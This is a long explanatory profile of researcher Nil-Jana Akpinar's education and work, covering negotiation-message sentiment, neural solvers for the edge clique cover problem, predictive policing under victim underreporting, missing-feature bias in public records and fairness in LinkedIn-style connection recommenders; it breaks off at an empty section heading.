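# Nil-Jana Akpinar: career and research from Carnegie Mellon to Amazon and Microsoft

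## Education in Freiburg and the start of the doctorate, 2012 to 2020

Nil-Jana Akpinar is a statistician and machine learning researcher. Much of her published work concerns algorithmic fairness, the study of whether an algorithm's errors and benefits fall unequally on different groups of people, and of how to correct this. Her CV of March 2026 (Akpinar) lists her as a senior applied scientist at Microsoft, where she has worked on AI safety and security since February 2026. Her degrees and posts, from the same CV, are these:

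| Dates | Degree or post | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| Oct 2012 – Sept 2015 | BSc Mathematics | University of Freiburg |
| Oct 2013 – Sept 2017 | BSc Economics | University of Freiburg |
| Oct 2015 – July 2018 | MSc Mathematics | University of Freiburg |
| Aug 2018 – May 2020 | MSc Statistics | Carnegie Mellon University |
| Aug 2018 – Aug 2023 | PhD Statistics and Machine Learning | Carnegie Mellon University |
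| May – Aug 2020 | Research engineering intern | LinkedIn |
| May – Aug 2021 | Machine learning engineering intern | LinkedIn |
| Sept 2023 – Aug 2025 | Postdoctoral scientist, Responsible AI | Amazon Web Services |
| Aug 2025 – present | Senior applied scientist (AI safety and security from Feb 2026) | Microsoft |

### Freiburg

Akpinar began studying mathematics at the University of Freiburg, in Germany, in 2012 and added economics a year later. According to her October 2020 CV, her bachelor's thesis in mathematics was on the p-adic logarithm and a version of Baker's theorem, a result in number theory about logarithms of algebraic numbers. From April 2016 to July 2018 she was a research assistant in the information systems department, where she analysed data, reviewed literature and prepared teaching materials. The German National Academic Foundation paid for her studies from 2013 to 2018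 and gave her a grant for a research visit to Concordia University in Montréal from September to November 2016.

In Montréal she worked with Gregory Kersten on the messages people send while bargaining online. Her economics thesis and first paper, which share a title, are both on this subject. In *The role of sentiment and cultural differences in the communication process*, Akpinar, Alfano and colleagues (2017) asked whether a friendly message draws a friendly reply, and whether cultural differences between the bargainers matter. The paper appeared in *Group Decision and Negotiation*, a conference volume edited by Schoop and Kilgour (2017). The researchers used 9,924 messages from 1,304 negotiations held between 2009 and 2016 on Inspire, a web system that randomly made one participant the buyer and the other the seller. They scored each message by subtracting the number of negative words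 from the number of positive words and dividing by the message's length.

Friendliness carried over from one message to the next, with one extra point of sentiment associated with about 0.21 points more in the following message. The researchers had expected a stronger association between cultures than within them, but it was 0.315 points when both people were born in the same country and 0.179 when they were not. These patterns are weak and the data are noisy, as the regressions explain less than five percent of the variation in sentiment and word counts don't detect irony.

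Akpinar and colleagues also found that whoever opened the negotiation got a payoff about three points higher on average. The gap was much wider among poor outcomes, with openers scoring 47 at the 20th percentile and the others 24. They conclude that opening reduces the risk of a bad result. That may be so, but nobody assigned the first move at random, and people who prepare well may be quicker to start.

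### The edge clique cover problem

Akpinar's master's thesis is titled *Heuristic Solvers for Edge Clique Cover Graph Problems Based on Deep Neural Networks*. A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them. For example, the points could be guests at a party, with a line joining any two who know each other. A clique is then a group of guests who all know each other. The edge clique cover problem is to find the smallest number of cliques that together contain every line.

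Among seven guests, guests 1 to 5 all know one another, guest 6 knows only 1 and 5, and guest 7 knows only 5. Three cliques cover all 13 acquaintances: the first five guests, the trio 1, 5 and 6, and the pair 5 and 7. Two cliques are not enough, because no two of the pairs 2–3, 1–6 and 5–7 fit in the same clique. In other small cases, the smallest cover is harder to see. If every two corners of a die that share a face are joined, five cliques are enough, one fewer than in the cover formed by the six faces.

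The problem is NP-hard, so in practice exact search quickly becomes unworkable as graphs grow. Because the problem arises in areas such as compiler design and the study of protein networks, people use heuristics, which are quick methods that usually give a good answer but guarantee nothing. In 2017 Akpinar and Stefan Feuerriegel presented a neural-network solver for graph problems at the annual meeting of INFORMS, an operations research society. In *Sample Complexity Bounds for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Akpinar, Kratzwald and Feuerriegel (2019) then studied the clique problem and the theoretical question of how many solved examples such a network needs.

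Their network never searches for cliques. It learns from graphs with known answers to predict the number for a new graph. A graph with *n* points becomes a grid of *n* × *n* zeros and ones, which the researchers string out into a list of *n*² entries. A recurrent neural network reads the list one entry at a time and keeps a running memory, a vector *h*, which it updates at step *i* by the rule

*h*ᵢ = max(0, *b* + *W*ᵀ*h*ᵢ₋₁ + *U*ᵀ*x*ᵢ)

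Here *x*ᵢ is the current entry, and training adjusts the weights *W*, *U* and *b*. Every step uses the same weights, so a longer input needs more steps but no new weights. A weighted sum of the final memory gives the prediction.

Sample complexity is the number of training examples enough to guarantee, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the trained network's average squared error on new cases is within ε of the lowest any setting of its weights could achieve. For a network with a memory of *a* numbers and inputs of length at most *L*, Akpinar and colleagues proved that this number grows no faster than *a*⁴*L*/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. The proof bounds the network's capacity to fit arbitrary patterns by multiplying its number of adjustable weights, roughly *a*², by the number of arithmetic operations needed to process one input, roughly 2*a*²*L*. The product grows like *a*⁴*L*.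 For graphs, *a* is *n* and *L* is *n*², so the bound is *n*⁶/ε², which grows much more slowly with *n* than the exponential number of possible graphs. Earlier work had bounds for other kinds of network, but none for recurrent networks that output a real number.

The bound is nearly useless as practical advice, which the paper acknowledges fairly openly. With ε and δ both at 0.1 and graphs of up to ten points, it requires 5.82 percent of all possible graphs, or about two trillion examples. The number is so large because the bound holds for any distribution of data. The bound also assumes that training reliably finds almost the best fit to the examples, and it doesn't show whether the best fit is any good.

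The experiments fill some of that gap. On random graphs of 10 to 18 points, about 4,000 examples were often enough for reasonable predictions. With enough data, the neural networks matched the one established heuristic, from 1973, and often beat it. They could still beat it after the researchers had added errors of ten percent or more to the training answers. The experiments stopped at 18 points because nobody could compute the true answers needed to train on larger graphs. The network outputs only the number of cliques, so finding the cliques themselves requires another method. AAAI, a large AI conference, accepted the work as a student abstract in 2020, and Akpinar won the conference's award for the best three-minute student presentation.

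### The joint doctorate at Carnegie Mellon

In August 2018 Akpinar moved to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, where her doctorate was shared between the Department of Statistics and Data Science and the Machine Learning Department. According to the university's current *Statistics/Machine Learning Joint Ph.D. Degree*, students complete the core of the statistics doctorate and further requirements from the machine learning department. The first year is mostly statistical theory, regression and computing. Students also do a long applied project with an investigator from outside the department, which is supposed to produce a publishable paper. They take advanced machine learning in the second year, propose a thesis in the third, and then write the dissertation. The university says applicants now enter one of the two doctorates first and can apply to the joint programme after at least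 a year. Akpinar's courses included causal inference, and she sat in on Hoda Heidari's class on fairness, explainability and accountability in machine learning.

Her advisors were Alexandra Chouldechova and Zachary Lipton. Chouldechova was a professor at the university's Heinz College from 2014 to 2024 and is now at Microsoft Research. According to her profile there, she studies fairness and accountability in systems that inform decisions about people, with a focus on criminal justice and human services. She was best known for a result about scores that predict whether a defendant will commit another crime, which is explained in the example below. Lipton held a joint post in the business school and the machine learning department. He was known for *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), which argues that researchers mean several different things when they call a model "interpretable".

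Akpinar's first paper on data from Carnegie Mellon was *Analyzing Student Strategies In Blended Courses Using Clickstream Data* (2020), written with Ramdas and Acar. The three studied how students use course software and whether their habits predict their grades. A blended course combines classroom teaching with such software. The data covered 138,960 clicks by 164 students over seven weeks of a second-year computer science course in spring 2019.

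The researchers first split each student's clicks into study sessions. A new session began when the student reloaded the course or paused for too long, which meant 60 minutes if they had just opened lecture notes or homework and 5 minutes otherwise. The researchers then took the most frequent sequences of three to five clicks and grouped similar ones into nine strategies, such as catching up on course news or reviewing lecture notes in depth. To check these, they used a topic model, which normally finds themes in documents, and treated sessions as documents and clicks as words. It found nearly the same strategies.

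Using these habits, a model could tell exam weeks from homework weeks with 93.9 percent accuracy on data it had not seen, compared with about 72 percent for always guessing "homework". Before exams, students turned to lecture notes and practice exams. Grades were harder to predict. Predictions of homework grades were typically off by about 23 percentage points (a mean squared error of 0.054), and the elaborate strategies contributed less to them than class attendance or simple counts of sessions and clicks. Students who attended at least one lecture in a week averaged 76.6 percent on that week's homework, compared with 55.9 percent for those who attended none. Akpinar and colleagues suggest that such methods could help build early warning systems for struggling students, but they had to leave out everyone who dropped the course, the group it is most important to identify early.

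### Algorithmic fairness

Statisticians commonly worry about who is missing from the data and why. In algorithmic fairness this worry becomes central, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model applies the same rules to two groups of 1,000 people leaving prison and flags some of them as likely to commit another crime.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| People flagged | 500 | 200 |
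| Flagged people who reoffend | 400 | 160 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 80% |
| Share of reoffenders the model misses | 20% | 20% |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 20% (100 of 500) | 5% (40 of 800) |

Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, and the model fails to flag the same share of reoffenders in each. But among people who would not reoffend, those in group A are four times as likely to be flagged as those in group B.

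No better programming removes this. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the quantities hang together by arithmetic. If *p* is the share of a group that reoffends, *v* the share of flags that are correct and *m* the share of reoffenders missed, then

share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

For group A this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20 percent; for group B it is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5 percent. When *p* differs between groups, an imperfect model that correctly flags anyone cannot equalise all three error measures. Somebody has to decide whether it is worse to wrongly flag people more often in one group or to have flags that are less reliable for one group.

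That argument takes *p* as given, but courts and police observe only arrests or reports. These serve as a proxy for reoffending, meaning a measured quantity that stands in for one nobody can observe directly. Suppose that 500 people reoffend in each group, but only 200 of those in group B ever enter the records. The table above would look the same, but the difference between the groups would come entirely from record-keeping. The error rates for group B would also be wrong. The model flags only 200 people in that group, so it misses at least 300 of the 500 who reoffend, which is at least 60 percent rather than the 20 percent in the table. To discover this, one has to know how cases get into the records, since recalculating the table would not reveal it.

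By October 2020, Akpinar and Chouldechova had submitted a paper on a real example of this problem, crimes that victims do not report to the police. Akpinar later wrote her doctoral thesis, *The Role of Noise, Proxies, and Dynamics in Algorithmic Fairness*, on similar questions.

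## Doctoral research on crime reports and incomplete public records, 2020 to 2024

### The dispute over predictive policing

Police departments use predictive policing software to decide where to patrol. The software uses records of past crimes to identify small areas, or hot spots, where more crime is likely soon. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran drug crime records from Oakland, California, through an algorithm published by PredPol, one of the largest American vendors. According to The Markup (2021), a news organisation, the algorithm would have disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods, although surveys suggest that people of all races use drugs at similar rates. Critics feared a feedback loop, in which more patrols in a neighbourhood lead to more arrests there, and the software then uses the arrest data to recommend more patrols.

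The vendors replied that their products didn't work this way. PredPol said it used neither arrests nor drug offences, and the makers of HunchLab, a rival product, said their crime data came from victims. The reply has some merit, because Danielle Ensign and colleagues had shown mathematically in 2018 that a system can avoid the loop if it ignores crimes that police discover themselves. But this works only if victims' reports accurately reflect crime, and they often don't. In the United States in 2018, victims reported 63 percent of robberies, 38 percent of simple assaults and 25 percent of rapes and sexual assaults.

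If crime reporting also varies between neighbourhoods, predictive policing software could send police to the wrong places even if its data include no arrests. De-Arteaga and Maria Cuellar had raised this possibility in a 2020 magazine column. In *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (2021), Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova set out to measure how large the error could be. Since police records leave out unreported crimes, they simulated a city in which they knew about every crime.

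### A simulated Bogotá

They needed to know how often people in each part of a city fall victim to crime and how often they report it. Few cities have such figures, but Bogotá's chamber of commerce surveys about 10,000 residents twice a year. In the first half of 2014, the share of residents who had been victims ranged from 5 to 18 percent across the city's 19 urban districts. The share of victims who had reported the crime to the police ranged from 13 to 33 percent.

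The researchers generated the crimes with a self-exciting point process, the type of model behind PredPol's software. Such models have their roots in seismology, since one earthquake often sets off others nearby. Similarly, burglars return to the same streets and gang attacks provoke revenge. The expected rate of crime at location (*x*, *y*) and time *t* is

λ(*x*, *y*, *t*) = μ(*x*, *y*) + Σₖ *g*(*t* − *t*ₖ, *x* − *x*ₖ, *y* − *y*ₖ)

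Here μ is the background rate at that location. The sum runs over every earlier crime *k*, and each one adds some risk:

*g*(*t*, *x*, *y*) = θω · exp(−ω*t*) · exp(−*x*²/2σ₁²) · exp(−*y*²/2σ₂²)

The added risk fades over time at a rate set by ω and over distance at a rate set by σ₁ and σ₂. The parameter θ scales the whole effect. Adding up λ over an area gives the expected number of crimes there.

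Nobody records which crimes set off which others, so the fitting procedure has to estimate this. It starts with a guess at the model's settings and calculates the probability that each crime triggered each later one. It then re-estimates the settings from those probabilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

Each simulation covered six years. The researchers adjusted the number of crimes in each district to match its population and victimisation rate. They then made a second dataset that included each crime with a probability equal to its district's reporting rate. After discarding the first 500 days, they trained one model on all crimes from the next 1,500 days and another on only the reported crimes. On each of 189 further days, each model ranked the city's 1 km squares by predicted crime, and its top 50, about 5.7 percent of the city's area, became its hot spots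 for that day. The researchers ran this procedure 50 times, generating new crimes each time. Because the fitted models closely resembled the process that generated the crimes, nearly all the extra error in the second model came from the missing reports.

The model trained on all crimes gave every district about the right number of hot spots, but the model trained on reported crimes did much worse. Usaquén has the city's highest victimisation rate, at 18 percent, and its lowest reporting rate, at 13 percent. The model trained on reported crimes gave the district, on average, only 20.4 percent of its true number of hot spots. Kennedy, where victims report 28 percent of crimes, got 126.1 percent, or about 3.3 squares too many each day.

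Districts also differed in how much crime a square needed before it became a hot spot:

| District | Share of crimes that victims report | Lowest expected crimes per day in a predicted hot spot, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Rafael Uribe Uribe | 15% | 0.73 |
| Usaquén | 13% | 0.62 |
| Puente Aranda | 32% | 0.32 |
| Kennedy | 28% | 0.27 |

A square in Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy to be predicted as a hot spot. With complete data, the level was about 0.5 in all districts that regularly had hot spots. These numbers are for a city with a fortieth of Bogotá's population, which the researchers used to save computing time. A much simpler model, a weighted average of each square's recent crimes, produced similar disparities, so the problem is not limited to PredPol's method.

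### Why knowing the reporting rates is not enough

Akpinar and colleagues tried to correct for underreporting by dividing each prediction by the district's reporting rate. Most districts then got roughly the right number of hot spots, but often in the wrong squares. Suppose two squares in Usaquén each have 23 crimes. At a reporting rate of 13 percent, each should produce about three reports, but by chance one may produce one report and the other five. Dividing by 0.13 gives about 8 crimes in the first square and 38 in the second. The total is right, but police would go to the second square and neglect the first.

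The researchers conclude that a full repair would require a reporting rate for every square, which is impossible to obtain in practice. Even that might not be enough, because victims throughout a district in their simulation are equally likely to report a crime, so a perfect survey of each square would find the same rate as the district's. The remaining error comes from which crimes victims happened to report. Chance matters more when numbers are small, so shrinking the population probably made the repair look worse than it would with the full population. But reporting rates in a real city also vary within districts, which would make the repair harder.

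The simulation also differs from a real city in other ways. The survey recorded where victims live, while police need to know where crimes happen. The simulated patrols had no effect on crime or on people's willingness to report it. In a trial in Pittsburgh, serious violent crime fell by 34 percent in temporary hot spots and 24 percent in chronic ones, although a trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no evidence of a reduction. Where patrols do deter crime, reports fall, and the software may move police away from the places where they are reducing crime.

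### Reception and the Amazon fellowship

The press coverage listed in Akpinar's CV includes a February 2021 *MIT Technology Review* article headlined "Predictive policing is still racist – whatever data it uses" and a July *El País* article with a headline about why such algorithms are so hard on the poorest.

Both headlines go further than the study. Akpinar and colleagues had no data on the race of the people in the survey, and they found no clear link between a district's wealth and its reporting rate. Reporting rates were below average both in Usaquén, one of Bogotá's richest districts, and in Ciudad Bolívar, which has large slums and a rate of 17 percent. The districts with too many predicted hot spots were middle and working class.

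The direction of the error in an American city is also unclear. The researchers cite work by Min Xie and Janet Lauritsen in which victims reported 44 percent of assaults by Black people on Black people, compared with 25 to 33 percent for other racial pairings. Where that pattern holds, software trained on reports could send too many patrols to Black neighbourhoods. But Matthew Desmond and colleagues found that people in Milwaukee's Black neighbourhoods became much less likely to report crimes after news of police violence against an unarmed Black man, which would have the opposite effect.

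In December 2021, The Markup published better evidence on race, based on actual predictions that PredPol's software had made for police. *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) found that the fewer white residents an area had, the more likely the software was to predict crime there. Poorer areas also got more predictions than richer ones. The analysis can't separate the effect of reporting from real differences in crime, but it shows a racial pattern in the predictions, which the Bogotá study could not.

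Amazon gave Graduate Research Fellowships to Akpinar and four other Carnegie Mellon students in May 2021. According to Kish (2021), in *Two Dietrich Students Named Amazon Graduate Research Fellows*, Akpinar planned to use hers for research on detecting bias in algorithms, including the effect of crime reporting on predictive policing. The fellows had no obligation to Amazon.

### A tool for testing fairness methods

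In Bogotá the researchers could measure the harm done by missing reports because they had the complete data for comparison. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022) presents general software based on the same idea. A user starts with data assumed to be unbiased, usually synthetic, and sets part of it aside. The user then damages the rest in a chosen way, for example by deleting some people or mislabeling them, and trains a model on it with a method meant to make the model fair. Finally, the software compares the model's predictions with the untouched data, which can reveal that a method looks successful on the damaged data but does little for accuracy on the untouched data.

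They mainly tested Equalized Odds, which requires a model's error rates to be equal across groups, both among people who have the outcome in question and among people who do not. In 2020 Avrim Blum and Kevin Stangl had proved that this requirement can completely undo the damage done when people with a positive outcome are lost from a minority group's data. The result was striking because researchers usually assume that fairness reduces accuracy. But the proof assumes unlimited data and an outcome that is equally common in both groups.

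With 300 training examples, a model trained under the requirement agreed with the best possible model on 83.7 percent of predictions. Agreement rose to 94.2 percent with 3,000 examples and 98.2 percent with 30,000, which is a large number of examples for a model with seven adjustable parameters. With 3,000 examples, it was better to train without the requirement when no more than a fifth of the minority's positive cases had been deleted.

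Results were worse when the groups had different outcome rates. When the outcome occurred in 80 percent of the majority but 50 percent of the minority, agreement for the minority fell to 42.3 percent, even with 30,000 examples. The best possible model then has unequal error rates, so requiring equal error rates rules it out. Akpinar and colleagues recommend the tool only for research and teaching because the bias it adds to data is much simpler than the bias in real data.

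### The thesis and the problem of missing features

The title of Akpinar's 2023 thesis names noise, proxies and dynamics, which describe her research from these years well. In the policing study, reported crimes are a proxy for all crimes. Dynamics, or how a system's effects build up over time, are central to her work on recommender systems. Noise can affect features, the information about a person or place that a model uses to make a prediction. Even when a model learns from perfectly accurate outcomes, it can treat two groups differently because its features are less complete for one of them.

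In *The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness*, Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova (2024) examined a form of incomplete data that is common in government records. Akpinar did the work at Carnegie Mellon, though the paper came out after she had moved to Amazon. American public agencies can routinely see the medical claims of people on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, but not those of the privately insured. If a privately insured patient has ten mental health appointments, the agency's records may show zero, the same as for someone who had none. The writer Virginia Eubanks had argued that, for this reason, a tool for screening reports of child maltreatment in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, unfairly targeted poor families.

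In the researchers' model, a person's true features *z* determine the outcome by *y* = α + β*z*. The agency sees only *x* = ξ*z*, where ξ is 1 with probability *m* and otherwise 0. The probability *m* differs between groups, and nobody observes ξ, so a recorded zero may be a true zero or a missing value.

In an invented example, a Medicaid group and a privately insured group each contain 60 people who had ten appointments and 40 who had none. A person's true risk score is twice their number of appointments. The records are complete for the Medicaid group but include only 20 of the 60 privately insured people who had appointments, so *m* is one third for that group. An agency wants to select the 110 people at highest risk and breaks ties at random.

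| | Medicaid | Private |
|---|---|---|
| People who had ten appointments | 60 | 60 |
| People with ten appointments on record | 60 | 20 |
| Selected using complete data | 55 | 55 |
| Selected using the records | 70 | 40 |
| Selected after replacing zeros with group averages | 60 | 50 |

The records contain 120 zeros, 40 of which are false. People with a recorded zero therefore have an average risk score of 6.7, and a model fitted to the records adds only 1.33 points per appointment instead of 2. Akpinar and colleagues proved that this weakening occurs in general if the features have the same distribution in both groups. As more values go missing, the model puts less weight on the flawed feature and more on other features correlated with it.

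The group with more missing data is usually selected too rarely when the cutoff is high, because missing information pulls its predictions towards the average. The opposite can happen when the effects of different features offset one another. The researchers found one such case, which they call somewhat artificial, when they set defendants' ages to zero in their experiments.

### Standard methods and the proposed repair

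Statisticians have many methods for missing data, but most need to know which values are missing. The researchers adapted three of them, and none worked reliably:

- Dropping the flawed feature also removes real differences. In income data, a model without hours worked selected too many women as high earners, because women in the data worked 35.4 hours a week on average and men 40.1.
- Multiple imputation fills in missing values with plausible guesses based on a person's other features. Here it has to replace every zero, including the real ones. In data on criminal defendants, many people really had no prior offences, and the method reversed the disparity instead of removing it.
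- Dropping everyone with a zero lets the model learn the correct relationship, but its inputs are still wrong when it makes predictions. This did more harm than ignoring the problem, because a model trained on flawed records at least learns to rely on other features.

Since the missing values do damage both in training and in prediction, Akpinar and colleagues proposed a separate repair for each. In training, a model tries to minimise a loss, which measures how wrong its predictions are. They replaced the usual loss with

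corrected loss = (1/*m*) × loss with the recorded value − ((1 − *m*)/*m*) × loss with the value set to zero

If the value is missing, the two losses are the same, so the formula gives the loss at zero. If it is present, the formula gives extra weight to the loss at the true value and subtracts some of the loss at zero. On average across both cases, the loss-at-zero terms cancel, leaving the loss that the true data would have given.

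For prediction, they replaced each recorded zero with the average true value among people in the same group whose record shows zero:

replacement = average recorded value × (1/*m* − 1) / share of recorded zeros

For the private group in the example, this is 2 × (3 − 1)/0.8, or 5 appointments. The last row of the table shows that the selection is then much closer to equal. But the agency picks the extra 30 privately insured people at random from 80 with a recorded zero, only half of whom really had appointments. As in Bogotá, the repair gets the totals about right but doesn't identify the right cases.

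Both repairs require *m*, which the agency usually has to estimate. The researchers trained a model to predict, from all other information, whether a person's recorded value was above zero, and averaged its predictions over the people whose value was above zero. This worked well when many values were missing. When none were missing, the estimate was 0.81 instead of 1, so an agency could end up correcting complete data. The group-specific repair also requires the agency to know which group each person belongs to, and agencies often don't know who has private insurance.

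### Experiments and the birth records

The researchers used four datasets:

| Dataset | People | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (criminal defendants) | 7,214 | New offence within two years |
| German credit | 1,000 | Good credit |
| California census survey, 2018 | 195,665 | Income over $50,000 |
| Births in one US county | 39,365 | Foster care within three years |

In the first three, they replaced between 0 and 90 percent of one group's values for one feature with zeros. Missing data on education, working hours or prior offences led the models to select the affected group too rarely, and the problem worsened as more values went missing. Missing values had little effect in the German data. On the COMPAS data, the proposed repairs reduced the disparity considerably with no visible loss of accuracy.

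The researchers claim only "some success" for the repairs in the abstract, but write in the discussion that the repairs reduced disparities "considerably". The abstract's wording is safer because, for these experiments, the researchers had replaced the real outcomes with scores from a linear formula, which suits their method, and had deleted the values at random within each group. They leave tests of the repairs in real public services to future work.

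The researchers studied the problem in a more realistic setting using birth records with real outcomes. They built a model similar to one for Hello Baby, an Allegheny County programme that offers support to families with newborns. When they deleted the remaining mental and behavioural health data for mothers without Medicaid, the model selected mothers on Medicaid about 10 percent more often. The full effect may be larger, because the original records probably already lacked much of this information. Black mothers in the county were more likely to be on Medicaid, so part of the increase fell on them.

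Leaving out all the health data reversed the disparity between insurance groups, but when the model selected less than about 7 percent of families, it selected Black families significantly more often. Whether that harms them depends on what families are selected for. Hello Baby is voluntary, so a family the model wrongly passes over may lose an offer of help, whereas a family wrongly selected for a child welfare investigation comes under scrutiny.

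## LinkedIn internships and research on recommendation systems, 2020 to 2025

### Two summers at LinkedIn

Akpinar spent two summers of her doctorate as an intern at LinkedIn. In 2020 she worked on privacy in the anti-abuse team. Her CV says she built software to find and remove private information in what members post. It used named entity recognition, which labels words that refer to things such as people, places and organisations. She then worked with LinkedIn's engineers to add the software to their internal tools.

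Her second internship, on the Responsible AI team in 2021, led to a paper about recommender systems of the "People You May Know" type. A recommender system is software that chooses which people, posts or products to show a user. Recommending people creates a feedback loop, because each new connection changes the network that the system uses for its next recommendations. Researchers usually checked whether such a system was fair at one moment, or on average over a period. Akpinar and her LinkedIn co-authors Cyrus DiCiccio, Preetam Nandy and Kinjal Basu wanted to know what happens to people's networks if a fairness rule stays in force for a long time.

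### A network of 1,000 members

Akpinar, Nandy and colleagues (2022), in *Long-term Dynamics of Fairness Intervention in Connection Recommender Systems*, simulated a site with 1,000 members, 65 percent of them in a majority group and 35 percent in a minority group. With their settings, majority members start with about 34 connections on average and minority members with about 26, a lead of 30 percent. The simulation runs for 2,500 time steps, and each step works as follows:

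1. Some members look for new connections. Those with larger networks do so more often. A member with 34 connections looks about every 600 steps on average, and one with 26 about every 660.
2. For each of these members, the system estimates the chance of a connection with everyone they are not yet connected to. The chance depends on the size of the searching member's network, the number of connections the two share and how similar they are. Similarity has a tenth of the weight of each of the others.
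3. The system draws up a ranked list of 20 people, aiming for as many connections as possible. It allows for the fact that people pay most attention to the top of a list, so the third place counts half as much as the first.
4. The searching member connects with the people on the list for whom a fresh estimate of the chance, adjusted for their place, is high enough.

The system doesn't use group membership in its estimates, but majority members still get higher scores because they have larger networks and share more connections with one another.

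The researchers ran the simulation 10 times under each of three conditions: no intervention, demographic parity of exposure, and dynamic parity of utility. Demographic parity of exposure requires the system to show both groups at the same average rate per member. Dynamic parity of utility requires that members of both groups have the same expected number of new connections from appearing on a list.

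Without intervention, the majority's lead in average network size grew from 30 to 60 percent. Within each group, the members who gained most tended to have started with large networks.

Demographic parity worked when judged by exposure alone, as the majority's share of exposure fell from 75.5 to 66.3 percent, close to its share of the population. But the gap in network size kept widening, though more slowly. At the end, minority members had on average only 2.1 more connections than they would have had without the rule, and the median gain was one connection.

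The rule failed to close the gap because being seen is only one step towards a connection. Majority members still looked at recommendations more often, and the people they saw were more likely to become connections. Each new connection enlarged their networks, which led them to look at recommendations and form connections more often, and exposure parity did not change this part of the loop.

Dynamic parity of utility did slightly better, with an average gain of 2.6 connections for minority members. Of the people who gained a connection by appearing on someone's list, 65.4 percent belonged to the majority, almost exactly the fair share. But the person viewing the list also gained a connection, and was more often from the majority. Counting both sides, 68.7 percent of new connections went to majority members, so the gap still grew. Akpinar and colleagues conclude that a platform would also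 have to correct for who uses recommendations and how much they benefit.

### The theorem

The simulation is too complex for a mathematical proof, so the researchers also analysed a simpler network model devised by Chen Avin and colleagues. One newcomer joins at each step and belongs to the minority with probability *r*. The system suggests an existing member, with a probability proportional to that member's number of connections. A majority newcomer accepts a suggested member of their own group with probability *p*₀ and of the other group with probability 1 − *p*₀. For a minority newcomer, these probabilities are *p*₁ and 1 − *p*₁. The system keeps making suggestions until the newcomer accepts one. Values of *p*₀ and *p*₁ above one half represent homophily, a preference for people like oneself.

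With exposure parity, the system first picks a group, choosing the minority with probability *r*, and only then picks a member of it by number of connections. Theorem 5.1 gives the share of all connections that the minority holds in the long run, counting each connection once for each of its two members:

α = ½ × [1 + *rA* − (1 − *r*)*B*]

*A* = *rp*₁ / [*rp*₁ + (1 − *r*)(1 − *p*₁)]

*B* = (1 − *r*)*p*₀ / [(1 − *r*)*p*₀ + *r*(1 − *p*₀)]

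Here *A* is the probability that a minority newcomer ends up connected to a minority member, and *B* is the same probability within the majority. Each step adds two connection endpoints, and the term in square brackets is the average number of these that belong to minority members. The starting network has no effect on the limit.

Suppose that *r* is 0.35, as in the simulation, and that both groups have a same-group preference of 0.7. Then *A* is 0.245/0.44, or 0.557, and *B* is 0.455/0.56, or 0.813. The minority's share is ½ × (1 + 0.195 − 0.528), or 33.3 percent, although a fair share would be 35 percent. Without intervention, the system's suggestions follow the groups' shares of connections instead of their shares of the population. That means replacing *r* with α inside *A* and *B* and solving for α, which gives 32.2 percent. The figures in this table are a calculation from the paper's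 model, not results that the researchers reported:

| | No intervention | Exposure parity | Rule that adjusts to the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority newcomers who connect within their group | 52.6% | 55.7% | 35% |
| Majority newcomers who connect within their group | 83.1% | 81.3% | 65% |
| Minority's long-run share of connections | 32.2% | 33.3% | 35% |
| Majority's lead in average network size | 13% | 8% | 0% |

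Exposure parity removes about two fifths of the majority's lead. The rest comes from each group's preference for its own members. This preference is equally strong in both groups, but a majority newcomer easily finds members of their own group, while a minority newcomer often turns down several majority members and then accepts one. If neither group had a preference (*p*₀ = *p*₁ = 0.5), the minority would get its 35 percent with or without exposure parity.

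The last column shows another rule the researchers proposed, in which the system discards some suggestions before anyone sees them and keeps adjusting how many as the network changes. Once network sizes are equal in this example, it has to discard 70 percent of same-group suggestions and 30 percent of the others. These rates exactly cancel people's preference for their own group, which some members might resent. The paper's printed formula for majority newcomers has algebra errors and can't produce these numbers, but the correct formula follows easily from the same argument.

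### Evidence beyond the simulation

The researchers used no data from LinkedIn's members. A simulation can still show that equal exposure doesn't guarantee equal networks, if the gap grows in one plausible network where exposure is nearly equal. Simulation also lets researchers compare rules from identical starting points, which is difficult on a live site because members in one arm of an experiment connect with members in another.

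The simulation can't show whether there is a gap on LinkedIn or how large it is. Akpinar and colleagues chose how strongly a large network increases a member's activity and success, and much of the result depends on those choices. They acknowledge that people with very large networks might stop looking for contacts and wait for invitations. In the simulation, members never leave the site, drop a connection, or find a contact without the recommender.

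*Inducing Efficient and Equitable Professional Networks Through Link Recommendations* (Dwork, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers some outside support for the idea that being seen is not enough. It cites field evidence that people on such platforms accept connection requests from minority members less often. The paper's own theoretical model has no built-in preference for one's own group. Members of a privileged group have more job opportunities to pass on, which makes them more attractive contacts, and they may find it worthwhile to connect only with one another. Inequality then grows even without recommendations. If inequality is large enough at the start, recommending connections between the groups reduces it and wastes fewer opportunities, because they more often reach someone who has none. In Akpinar's simpler model, by contrast, groups without a preference for their own members end up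 equal.

LinkedIn has audited its real recommender. According to VentureBeat's *LinkedIn says it reduced bias in its connection suggestion algorithm*, the company said its changes to People You May Know would "level the playing field" for members who have fewer connections and spend less time networking. Exposure parity neglects such members in the simulation. But LinkedIn's description of its own changes doesn't measure their long-term effect, and such measurements are rare. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, agree that a fairness rule applied at a single point in time may fail because the feedback loop keeps running. They also list the scarcity of validated models and long-term data among the field's main challenges.

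### Auditing recommender systems

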